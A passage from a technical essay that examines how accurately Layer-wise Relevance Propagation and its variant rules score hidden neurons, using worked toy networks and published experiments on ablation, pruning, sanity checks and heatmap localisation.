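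Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting one input to zero equals the input times the average gradient as the input moves from its original value to zero. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the original value. For A1, the average gradient is 1 and the gradient at the original value is 30. The two measures can also be close in practice. On one small digit classifier with tanh activations, they found that gradient times input predicted the effects of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods they tested.

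Deep networks have many more pieces. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the pieces are tiny and that their number grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. The gradient jumps at every border between pieces, even though the output changes continuously, and so LRP-0's scores jump too. If A1 falls from 0.98 to 0.96, the output only falls from 3.4 to 3, but A1's score drops from 29.4 to 0, and the scores of A2 and A3 change sign. A neuron deep in an image classifier may have thousands of such switches between it and the output, so two nearly identical photographs can give it very different scores.

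Ancona and colleagues measured how this affects input scores. They removed random groups of features from about a thousand samples per dataset and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the gradient-based methods, including LRP, poorly predicted whether a pixel's contribution was positive or negative. The scores of hidden neurons close to the output should be less affected, because there are fewer switches between those neurons and the output.

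### Biases and stabilisers

A bias absorbs part of a neuron's relevance only if the propagation rule includes the bias in its denominator. Leaving the bias out conserves the total relevance from one layer to the next.

If B1 had a bias of 0.9, its inputs would still sum to 0.1, but its activation would be 1, its relevance would be 10 and the output would be 13.

| | Bias in the denominator | Bias left out | Ablation effect |
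|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| A2 | −18 | −198 | −18 |
| A3 | −8 | −89 | −8 |
| Bias of B1 | 9 | none | 9 |

Both sets of scores add up to 13. With the bias in the denominator, three of the four scores are exact and A1's is three times too large. Without the bias, every score is at least ten times too large, because the rule divides a relevance of 10 by a sum of 0.1. In this case, the small denominator does cause an explosion. Nyiri and Gibaru's networks have biases, but their formula for LRP-0 leaves them out of the denominator, so their demonstration may include such explosions as well as ordinary gradient noise.

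Letting biases absorb relevance has a cost too. If they took a tenth of it at each of ten layers, only 35% would reach the bottom. Neurons in low layers would then score lower on average than neurons in high layers for a reason that has nothing to do with their effects, which matters to anyone who ranks the neurons of a whole network in a single list. (A negative bias works in the opposite direction and increases the relevance passed down.)

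The stabiliser in the epsilon rule, a small constant added to the size of the denominator, also absorbs relevance. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes this as the stabiliser's purpose when the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory. The loss is therefore uneven across neurons. In the original example without a bias, a stabiliser of 0.1 equals B1's pre-activation and doubles its denominator, so B1 loses half of its relevance, while B2 loses only about 3%. This lowers A1's score from 30 to 15, and the three scores add up to 3.4 instead of 4.

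### Redundant neurons

When either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, their scores can depend on how the rule treats biases. Suppose C1 and C2 both have activation 1 and feed two ReLU neurons, D1 = ReLU(C1 + C2) = 2 and D2 = ReLU(C1 + C2 − 1) = 1. The output is D1 − D2 = 1, and it would still be 1 if only one of C1 and C2 were active.

The relevance of D1 is 2 and that of D2 is −1. D1 passes 1 to each of C1 and C2. If the denominator includes the bias, D2 passes −1 to each of them and 1 to its bias, so C1 and C2 both score 0 and the bias receives all of the output's relevance. If the denominator excludes the bias, D2 passes −0.5 to each, so C1 and C2 both score 0.5.

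Both answers are valid. Deleting one neuron changes the output by 0, and each neuron's Shapley value is 0.5. One could also argue for scores of 1 each, since either neuron alone would have been enough, but those scores would not add up to the output. The previous example strongly supported putting the bias in the denominator, but here two zeros would mislead someone who wants to know which neurons carry the signal.

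A similar problem arises with max pooling, a common step in image classifiers that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. As *Not Just a Black Box* describes it, LRP gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. If two activations are 1.01 and 1, the larger gets a score of 1.01 and the other gets 0. Yet deleting the larger would lower the result by only 0.01, because the other would take its place.

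Ancona and colleagues found redundancy among pixels. For a network that recognised a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, but scoring each pixel by removing it alone gave that area low scores. When they deleted pixels in order of each method's scores, the single-removal scores had the larger effect at first, but integrated gradients had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that removing any one pixel in the middle mattered little, but removing several together mattered more.

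They also prove a general limit on the methods they compare, including LRP. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods can score inputs so that the scores in every group add up to the effect of removing that group. One number per input is too few to represent interactions between inputs. The limit also applies to hidden neurons such as A1, A2 and A3, because the layers above them form a network that takes their activations as inputs. Deleting A1 and A2 together lowers the output by 3, but their LRP-0 scores add up to 12 and their separate ablation effects add up to −17. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) attributes the missing interactions to the form of the score, which keeps only the terms in which each input appears alone.

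### The choice of reference point

LRP's developers have offered deep Taylor decomposition as a mathematical justification for some of its rules. A Taylor expansion estimates a function's value from its value and slope at another point, the reference point. For a single active ReLU neuron, the estimate is exact. If the neuron's relevance just reaches zero at the reference point, multiplying each input's change from that point by the slope for that input gives shares that add up to the whole relevance.

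Many reference points satisfy this condition. In 2016, Samek and colleagues derived the z+ rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions, by lowering the activations that contribute positively until the neuron's output is about to reach zero. Other reference points lead to other rules. The table shows four for B1, whose relevance of 1 has slopes of 30, −10 and −9 with respect to A1, A2 and A3.

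| Reference activations of A1, A2, A3 | Shares of B1's relevance | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 30, −20, −9 | LRP-0 |
| 0.967, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | z+ |
| 0.972, 2.009, 1.008 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.07 | w², which uses the nearest reference point |
| 0.989, 2.033, 1.037 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Equal split |

In the last row, a Taylor expansion justifies the crudest split we have seen, using a reference point that differs from the actual activations by less than 4%. Such points are easy to construct, because each lower neuron gets the share $s_i$ if its reference activation is $a_i-s_iz/w_i$, where $z$ is the upper neuron's pre-activation and the shares add up to 1. The only restriction is that ReLU activations cannot be negative. This limits A1's share to at most 30, which is the share LRP-0 gives it.

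Extending the argument to several layers requires another assumption, that a lower neuron's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor. Samek and colleagues argue that the factor depends very weakly on the neuron's own activation because two nested sums weaken the dependence. That may be reasonable in a wide layer, but it fails for A1, whose factor under the z+ rule rises from 1 to 15.5 if its activation doubles. Sixt and Landgraf object that no such constant can exist globally, and that it is plausible only if the reference point stays on the same linear piece as the input.

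Their main results are about applying the expansion layer after layer. The reference points must stay on the input's linear piece, and repeating the expansion does not enlarge the area they can be chosen from. If the reference points are fixed within each piece, the result is essentially the gradient times the distance from the reference, although the developers had introduced the theory partly to avoid noisy gradients. If the reference points move with the input, the result also depends on how they move, and any explanation can be justified by choosing that movement freely.

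Sixt and Landgraf then checked whether the standard rules choose reference points within the permitted area. They tested four rules on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, using 1,000 random inputs. The theory requires every reference point to have the same gradient as the input, and none of the rules met this requirement. For a version of the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, 38.7% of the reference points had the same gradient. These results show that the rules don't guarantee valid reference points, but the test doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are in a trained network.

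Researchers also disagree about whether scores from the z+ rule depend enough on the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues argued in 2020 that they do not, because multiplying many matrices of positive numbers produces nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point, so the class being explained affects little more than the scale of the scores. Arras and colleagues replied in 2022 that z+ heatmaps fell on the right objects in their test, which asked a network questions about computer-generated scenes. They suggested that the problem might become predominant only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Changing the question moved the heatmap, but explaining a wrong answer left it visually unchanged. They attribute the good results to the network's design, which feeds in the question below the final layers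 and so changes the activations themselves.

I find the criticism of the theory convincing. It removes a reason to trust the scores, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Neither the pruning results nor the equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient times activation depends on deep Taylor decomposition.

### Numerical faults and ambiguities

Some of these causes are numerical faults that a better formula can correct. For example, when B1 has a bias and the rule leaves it out, A1 scores 300, even though switching A1 off never changes the output by more than 30, whichever other neurons are active. That score is wrong by any of the standards considered so far. So are the scores when relevance explodes in sigmoid networks or vanishes because a stabiliser is too large. A rule can also reduce gradient noise, for instance by averaging over neighbouring linear pieces, but its scores then describe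 a region of inputs instead of a single input.

Redundancy and the choice of reference point make it ambiguous what a neuron's contribution is. We know the output for every combination of active and silent neurons for C1 and C2, but this does not determine whether each should score 0, 0.5 or 1. A new propagation rule can only implement one of these answers.

Whether A1's score of 30 in the original network is an error depends on what the score is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict the effect of ablation, 30 is an error, and the z+ reference point corrects it. But the same reference point gives A2 no share of B1's relevance, although deleting A2 would raise B1's contribution to the output by 20. If no one has decided what the score should predict, 30 just describes a different effect, that of increasing A1.

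Ambiguity may explain much of the disagreement among attribution methods in general. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to differences in what the methods treat as an absent feature, which reference they use and what quantity they conserve. They recommend that researchers report these choices with the scores.

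## What do the standard variants of the rule repair, and what do they distort?

In the standard variants of LRP-0, a neuron still divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, but in different proportions. All of them lower A1's inflated score of 30. Most do so by weakening or ignoring negative contributions, but this also changes the scores of A2 and A3, which matched their ablation effects under LRP-0.

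### The formulas

The epsilon rule adds a constant to the size of the denominator. With $z_k=\sum_i a_iw_{ik}$ for the pre-activation of the upper neuron $k$, it reads

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

The small constant that the epsilon rule adds to the denominator keeps the rule from dividing by a very small sum. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues describe its effect as sparsification, because the constant pushes the relevance of neurons with weak net contributions toward zero. As a side effect, relevance disappears, mostly at neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

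The gamma rule increases every positive weight by a factor of $1+\gamma$ before dividing. Writing $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight (the weight itself if it is positive, otherwise zero), the formula is

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

With $\gamma=0$, the LRP-$\gamma$ rule is the same as LRP-0. A larger $\gamma$ makes negative contributions count for less, so they no longer nearly cancel the positive ones. The total relevance stays the same, but the rule computes the scores from weights that differ from the network's.

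The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative ones separately, then combines the two results:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

All the terms in each denominator have the same sign, so nothing cancels. The usual settings are $\alpha=2,\beta=1$ and $\alpha=1,\beta=0$. (In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta$ is −1 where it is 1 here.)

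Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ keeps only the positive contributions. For ReLU activations, this is the z+ rule, which the gamma rule approaches as $\gamma$ grows. The z+ rule has no parameter to set, and Samek and colleagues suggest it as a default for every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network.

The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that the incoming activations aren't negative. ReLU guarantees this in the hidden layers, but pixels can have negative values after preprocessing, so the first layer has special rules. Problems can also arise at the output, which has no ReLU. If an output neuron receives contributions of 1 and −2, its logit is −1. The z+ rule assigns the whole −1 to the neuron that contributed 1, so the only neuron that raised the logit appears to have lowered it. The gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ doubles the positive contribution to 2, which makes the rule's denominator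 zero. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that an alpha-beta rule applied to a negative logit can reverse the sign of every score below it.

### The scores for A1, A2 and A3

B1 has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3, −2 and −0.9. B2 has a relevance of 3 and receives 0, 2 and 1. The table shows the resulting scores. Its last two columns show their summed squared errors against the ablation effects (1, −18, −8) and the Shapley values (15.5, −8, −3.5).

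| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 | Sum | Error, ablation | Error, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30 | −18 | −8 | 4 | 841 | 330.5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −8.1 | −3.5 | 3.4 | 315 | 0.3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4 | 451 | 289 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 7 | 549 | 337 |
| z+ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 481 | 330.5 |
| Zero for every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 389 | 316.5 |

The z+ rule gives A1 a score that exactly equals its ablation effect, because A1 is the only neuron that supports B1 and so receives all of B1's relevance. But A2 and A3 get positive scores although deleting them raises the output by 18 and 8. Their scores can't be negative because the rule ignores their effect on B1 and counts only their support for B2. An engineer therefore couldn't use these scores to find neurons that suppress the output.

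The three neurons' z+ scores of 1, 2 and 1 equal their activations. This is partly a coincidence of the weights, but every LRP score based on these rules is the neuron's activation times a factor that depends on the layers above. Under the z+ rule, that factor is a sum of positive terms. In a wide layer, these sums may differ little between neurons, and the scores would then rank the neurons in nearly the same order as their activations do. A test of z+ scores should therefore include the activations as a baseline.

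With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the rule counts negative contributions again, but A2's score moves even further from its effect. B1 sends 2 to A1, −0.69 to A2 and −0.31 to A3, which is reasonable. B2 has no negative inputs, so the rule doubles its positive messages and subtracts nothing. B2 receives 3 units of relevance but sends 6, which raises the total from 4 to 7. The condition $\alpha-\beta=1$ preserves relevance only at neurons that have inputs of both signs. If B2 had sent 3 units, A1, A2 and A3 would have scored 2, 1.31 and 0.69, almost the same as under the gamma rule.

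The epsilon rule does very well by the Shapley standard only because of the value of $\varepsilon$. A1 would score 27.3 with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2.7 with $\varepsilon=1$. Samek and colleagues interpret the rule as a Taylor expansion around a scaled-down copy of the activations, with the scaling factor $\varepsilon/(z+\varepsilon)$. For B1 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is one half. B1 still has half its relevance when its inputs are halved, and the rule leaves that half unassigned.

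The gamma rule can match the Shapley values exactly and still conserve relevance:

| γ | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 30 | −18 | −8 |
| 1/30 | 15.5 | −8 | −3.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.25 | −3 | −1.25 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| very large (z+) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gamma rule matches the Shapley value at $\gamma = 1/30$ because the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which neurons can be switched on. In half of these orders, A2 comes after A1 and lowers B1's activation. In the other half, A2 comes before A1, when B1 has no activation to lower. The same is true of A3, so on average A1 gets credit for its own contribution minus half of the negative contributions from A2 and A3. This is halfway between A1's score under LRP-0, which subtracts none of the negative contributions, and its score under z+, which subtracts all of them. The gamma rule gives this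 halfway score when $\gamma$ equals the upper neuron's pre-activation divided by the positive contribution it receives, here 0.1/3.

The $\gamma$ that matches the Shapley values therefore depends on the neuron and on the input. If A1's activation were 2 instead of 1, B1's pre-activation would be 3.1 and the positive contribution to it would be 6, so $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.52, more than fifteen times as large. A single constant for a whole layer can't match the Shapley values at neurons with different degrees of cancellation. The halfway relation also depends on B1 having only one positive input, and most neurons have many.

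The gamma rule guarantees a limit on amplification. With $\gamma=1$, an active neuron without a bias sends out messages whose absolute sizes total at most three times its relevance, however closely its inputs cancel. Under LRP-0, B1 sent out 59 times its relevance. The limit repairs the numerical fault, but the table shows that much else changes too. As $\gamma$ rises from 0.1 to 1, A2 and A3 go from opposing the output to supporting it, though the network stays the same.

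### Losing the explained class

Ignoring negative contributions also makes the pattern of relevance depend less on the starting neuron as it passes through more layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019), which analyzes methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule, argues that this follows from how LRP multiplies matrices. LRP passes relevance down one layer by multiplying the list of relevances by a matrix of fractions, in which each column describes how one upper neuron divides its relevance. Under the z+ rule, no fraction is negative and each column sums to 1. Passing relevance through many layers multiplies many such matrices, and the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all proportional to one another. In that limit, every starting neuron produces the same pattern of relevance below.

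Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. The explanation for one class starts with a relevance of 1 on the left neuron, and the explanation for another class starts with a relevance of 1 on the right neuron. One layer down, the left and right neurons score 0.7 and 0.3 for the first class and 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. For the first class, the scores are 0.532 and 0.468 after three layers and 0.505 and 0.495 after five, with the two values swapped for the second class. The scores still add up to 1, but they hardly depend on the class any more.

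Negative fractions can keep the difference between the classes from disappearing. If each neuron passes 1.5 times its score to the neuron below it and −0.5 times its score to the other, the scores after five layers are 16.5 and −15.5 for the first class, and the reverse for the second. The difference between the classes has grown, but the individual scores are much larger than the output, which is the inflation that the variants were meant to remove.

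According to *When Explanations Lie*, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ still converges, even though it uses negative contributions. LRP-0 does not converge, and neither does DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input.

The effect on a hidden neuron's score should depend on the neuron's depth. Only one or two matrices separate a neuron one or two layers below the output from the class, so its score can still distinguish classes. A neuron near the input may get almost the same score for "cat" as for "dog", apart from an overall scale. That may do no harm when removing neurons that no class needs, but it makes the score nearly useless for finding the neurons behind a particular decision.

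Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog, for which they explained the outputs "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" of the image classifier VGG-16. When they used a single alpha-beta rule throughout the network, the two heatmaps highlighted much the same areas. The LRP-0 heatmaps didn't clearly separate the animals either, and they were full of fine-grained noise. A rule's scores can depend strongly on the class even when the difference isn't visible in the heatmaps.

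### What randomisation tests show

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the upper layers by replacing their weights with random values, recomputing the heatmap and comparing it with the original. If the two heatmaps are very similar, the explanation apparently did not depend on the weights that turned the features into a decision. Sarpong and Commey describe failing such sanity checks as the typical fault of methods that modify the backward rule. Their example is guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass.

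The original proponents of the randomisation test suggested abandoning methods that do badly in it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six researchers, including Binder, had helped introduce LRP in 2015. They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, in which they blurred patches of an image and measured the change in the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test.

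They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that the randomisation test rewards noise. It usually measures similarity with SSIM, an index of how alike two images are, and one factor of SSIM for two heatmap patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Two unrelated random patterns have a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor very small. A method that produced random dots without looking at the network would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise in this respect, so a good result for a gradient method may come from its noise.

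The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the computation unchanged. The lower layers still extract the same features, and if they don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't make the output respond to it. Channels with large activations are also likely to contribute strongly to a randomised output. Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of VGG-16 above layer 12. The heatmaps for the true class still showed the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers, and still marked lake surface, skin and grass as irrelevant.

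In networks with shortcut connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the output can stay similar even when a layer is randomised. Randomising single layers of ResNet-34 often left the 1,000 class logits strongly correlated with the original ones. In such cases, a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

The same argument applies to hidden neurons. An inactive neuron has an LRP-0 score of zero whatever the weights above it are, and a very active one tends to get a large score. Randomising the weights from A1, A2 and A3 to the B neurons would still leave A2 with twice the activation of the others. Similar scores before and after randomisation would be suspicious only if they were more similar than the activations alone can explain.

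The result of a randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for or against a method. But this does not answer the argument about matrices, which follows from the z+ formula and needs no randomisation test. The occlusion results don't answer it either, because guided backpropagation also did well in them, and *When Explanations Lie* analyses that method for the same fault. If a photograph shows one prominent object, a heatmap that marks this object for every class will still predict which patches matter. The published version of the reply, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint called the test inadequate for ranking methods, while the published abstract says that researchers can overinterpret the test if they treat it as a primary criterion.

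*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another interpretation, in which the heatmaps of modified backward rules show the input information used in a decision rather than score the inputs. This fits A2 quite well, because its z+ score of 2 correctly indicates that B2 uses A2 but is a poor estimate of A2's effect on the output. Under this interpretation, however, the rule is no longer meant to estimate that effect, which is what pruning and intervention need from a neuron's score.

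### Different rules at different depths

LRP-0 scores stay specific to the class but become noisy with depth, while z+ removes the noise but loses that specificity. A composite is an attempt to combine the two by using different rules in different parts of the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe what had become common practice by 2019: the epsilon rule or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and a special rule in the first layer or first few layers. This special rule is often the flat rule, which deliberately blurs the heatmap by dividing relevance equally among all of a neuron's inputs.

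Adding a second output to the example shows why the rule used at the top layer matters. Let this output be B2 − (10 × B1) = 3 − 1 = 2, representing a class that B1 opposes. Using z+ throughout assigns the output's relevance of 2 entirely to B2, and A1, A2 and A3 score 0, 1.33 and 0.67. Using LRP-0 at the top and z+ below assigns −1 to B1 and 3 to B2, and the scores become −1, 2 and 1. The ablation effects for this class are −1, 22 and 10. The composite therefore matches the effect for A1 and gives all three neurons the correct sign, but its scores for A2 and A3 are still far too small. Both B neurons support the original output, so the two procedures give the same scores for it, and the composite doesn't correct the signs of A2 and A3.

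Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites by measuring the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box around an object. They used two networks, CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. To check that the networks relied on the objects, they covered either the object or its surroundings with a uniform colour, and found that covering the object lowered the class logit more than covering the surroundings did. The weighted scores in the table divide the share of relevance inside the box by the share of the image the box covers, which gives small objects more influence. The last column gives the unweighted share.

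| Rules | Pascal VOC, weighted | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, beta 1, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, alpha 1, beta 0 | 2.66 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 everywhere | 1.49 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

The table shows both faults. On Pascal VOC, where a photograph often contains objects of several classes, using only positive contributions in every layer did much worse than LRP-0. On ImageNet, where each image has one labelled class and the network is deeper (21 layers against 13), it did better than LRP-0. The composites did well on both datasets, but their advantage is less secure on ImageNet. There, by the plain measure, the composite with alpha 1 and beta 0 scored slightly below the same rule applied in every layer.

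A composite preserves the class even though its convolutional layers still multiply non-negative matrices, probably because a convolutional neuron takes input only from a small patch of the layer below. Relevance that the top layers send to the dog's part of the image therefore stays near the dog, however thoroughly it mixes among the channels at that position. This is enough for a heatmap, which adds up the channels anyway. It may not be enough for scoring a hidden neuron, because researchers then want to know which of several hundred channels at the same position mattered, and the mixing blurs that distinction. The localisation test can't detect this blurring.

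### Tuning the rules

A composite requires many choices, such as where to switch rules and how large to make $\gamma$ in each layer. Samek and colleagues recommend searching over these choices when an objective measure of explanation quality is available. Their examples suggest that the best setting may depend on the network and on how the scores are used. The epsilon rule worked well for a convolutional network that classified text. In a network that answered questions about computer-generated scenes, using the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 throughout the image part worked better than a composite. In typical image classifiers, that rule gave explanations with "somewhat too low selectivity" but worked very well for pruning.

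That last contrast suggests that a rule can produce mediocre heatmaps but still score hidden neurons well. This may be because pruning mainly requires the lowest scores to be reliable. Under the z+ rule, a neuron scores zero if it is inactive or if no chain of positive contributions connects it to the class. Deleting such a neuron may raise the logit, as deleting an inhibitor does, but it is unlikely to remove support for the correct answer. The high scores can be too unselective without affecting which neurons are pruned first.

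Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, chose their rules by a faithfulness score. The models they studied take the activity of a cell's genes as input, and in one task a simple classifier on top predicts the cell's type. To score a method, they ranked the input features by relevance and perturbed them one at a time, starting with the most relevant in one run and the least relevant in another. They tracked the logit of the predicted class in each run and subtracted the area under the first run's curve from the area under the second's. A larger difference means the ranking separated important inputs from unimportant ones more clearly.

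The table compares two sets of LRP rules, AH and AttnLRP, with other methods on three of the models. The two sets differ in how they treat the attention layers of transformers.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AH rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
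| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Random ranking | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

No rule set was best for every model, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used AH for the Gemma2 model and AttnLRP for the other two. The gain from choosing the better rule set was 4% to 15%, small compared with the difference between either LRP version and gradient times input. In a related model that predicts how a cell responds to perturbing one of its genes, swapping the two rule sets in one part of the network barely changed the input rankings, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

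An ablation of the same response model removed the signal that identifies the perturbed gene, and the correlation between predicted and observed responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP had assigned to this signal agreed fairly well with the resulting changes in the output (absolute rank correlation 0.814). This supports LRP's score for a whole input pathway, but not its scores for the neurons inside that pathway.

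Tuning $\gamma$ on input scores alone can leave the hidden neurons' scores undetermined. In the earlier case where A1, A2 and A3 all take their input from a single pixel, every value of $\gamma$ gives that pixel the correct score of 4. Testing only the pixel's score therefore can't show which $\gamma$ is better, although A1's score could be anything from 30 down to 1. In a real network many pixels constrain the choice, but the test still can't detect errors in hidden scores that cancel before they reach the pixels.

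The pruning experiments of Hatefi and colleagues are the best available evidence on whether rules tuned for heatmaps also score neurons well. In all three convolutional networks, their heatmap rules came within 0.03 of the rules tuned for pruning, so heatmap quality was a fairly good guide, at least for whole filters. It was not a good guide for the neurons in a vision transformer's linear layers, where even the plain epsilon rule did better than the heatmap rules.

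Tuning the rules on the ablation effects that the scores are supposed to predict would be more direct. One could ablate a sample of hidden neurons, choose the rule whose scores best match the measured effects, and check it on other neurons. This would at least reveal a rule that gives inhibitors the wrong sign. But the example suggests the gain would be limited. Even if $\gamma$ is fitted to A1, A2 and A3 themselves, the best value is about 0.058, which gives scores of 11.6, −5.3 and −2.3. The squared error against ablation is then 306, compared with 841 for LRP-0 and 389 for giving every neuron a score of zero. The fit can't get much closer because the gamma rule has only one adjustable number and, like every rule that conserves relevance, can't match all three effects.

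## Do later redistribution rules give more accurate neuron scores?

The standard variants lower A1's score from 30, but most of them also give positive scores to A2 and A3, two neurons that reduce the output. Researchers have since proposed rules that change other parts of the backward pass, such as the outputs it starts from or the division. Most were designed to improve heatmaps, so a good published result doesn't necessarily mean the scores of hidden neurons have improved.

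### Scoring influence instead of support

In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) target an overlap they found between positive and negative relevance in alpha-beta heatmaps. In a heatmap of a dog, for example, positive and negative pixels lie next to each other all over the animal. This happens because a very active neuron gets a large positive share of relevance from the upper neurons it excites and a large negative share from those it inhibits. The shares cancel, so the neuron gets a low score even though it strongly affected the layer above.

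Their rule scores the size of a neuron's influence and ignores its direction. Neuron $j$ contributes $z_{jk}=a_jw_{jk}$ to upper neuron $k$, with positive part $z^+$ and negative part $z^-$.

1. At the output, each neuron in the last hidden layer gets the absolute size of its contribution, rescaled so that the scores keep their original sum.
2. In every layer below, an upper neuron divides its relevance among its positive contributors and hands out an extra amount $\nu_k$ among its negative contributors, also as positive relevance:

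$$\nu_k=R_k\frac{\sum_i|z_{ik}^-|}{\sum_i|z_{ik}|},\qquad \bar R_j=\sum_k\left(\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}R_k+\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\nu_k\right)$$

3. Subtracting the same number from every active neuron removes the extra relevance and restores the total.

In the example, B1 and B2 start with 1 and 3. B1 sends 1 to A1 and an extra 0.49 to A2 and A3 together. Subtracting 0.16 from each neuron leaves A1 with 0.84, A2 with 2.18 and A3 with 0.99. These scores rank the neurons in the same order as their ablation effects (A2, A3, A1). LRP-0 got this order wrong. An engineer who pruned by these scores would correctly delete A1 first. But the scores don't show that A2 lowers the output. A negative score in this method means that a neuron has little influence, not that it lowers the output.

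The complaint about cancellation is also weaker for hidden neurons than for heatmaps. If a neuron adds 5 to the output by one route and subtracts 5 by another, deleting it leaves the output unchanged as long as no other neuron switches on or off, so a score near zero is correct.

Nam and colleagues tested their rule's pixel scores on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs by measuring the ratio of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it. For VGG-16, the ratio was 0.252 with their rule and 0.616 with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$). For ResNet-50, it was 0.164 against 0.302. The pixels their rule scored as positive had an average overlap of 62.2% with hand-drawn masks of the object, compared with 55.8% for the rule that uses only positive contributions. That is close to the overlap for methods trained specifically to find objects (57.3% to 64.2%). Blacking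 out up to 4,000 pixels that their rule scored as negative barely affected accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they did the same with the other methods that give negative scores.

The last result is consistent with what a negative score means in this method. The other results mostly depend on finding the main object, so a program that outlined it without using the network would also do well. Hidden layers are shown only as pictures of relevance summed over channels, so these tests don't measure how accurate the scores are for individual neurons.

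Scoring influence also makes it harder to tell classes apart. For the second output used earlier, B2 − (10 × B1) = 2, the method gives B1 a score of 0.5 and B2 a score of 1.5. These are half their scores for the first output, and every score in the layers below is also halved. The neurons therefore rank the same for both outputs, even though B1 supports one and opposes the other.

### Contrasting a class with its rivals

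One remedy is to change the relevance at the output, where the backward pass begins. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2020) cites two earlier proposals for doing so. One of them is contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp introduced in 2018. It assigns the class being explained a starting relevance equal to its logit, $y_t$, and assigns each of the other $N-1$ classes $-y_t/(N-1)$. Relevance that reaches a neuron equally from every class should then cancel.

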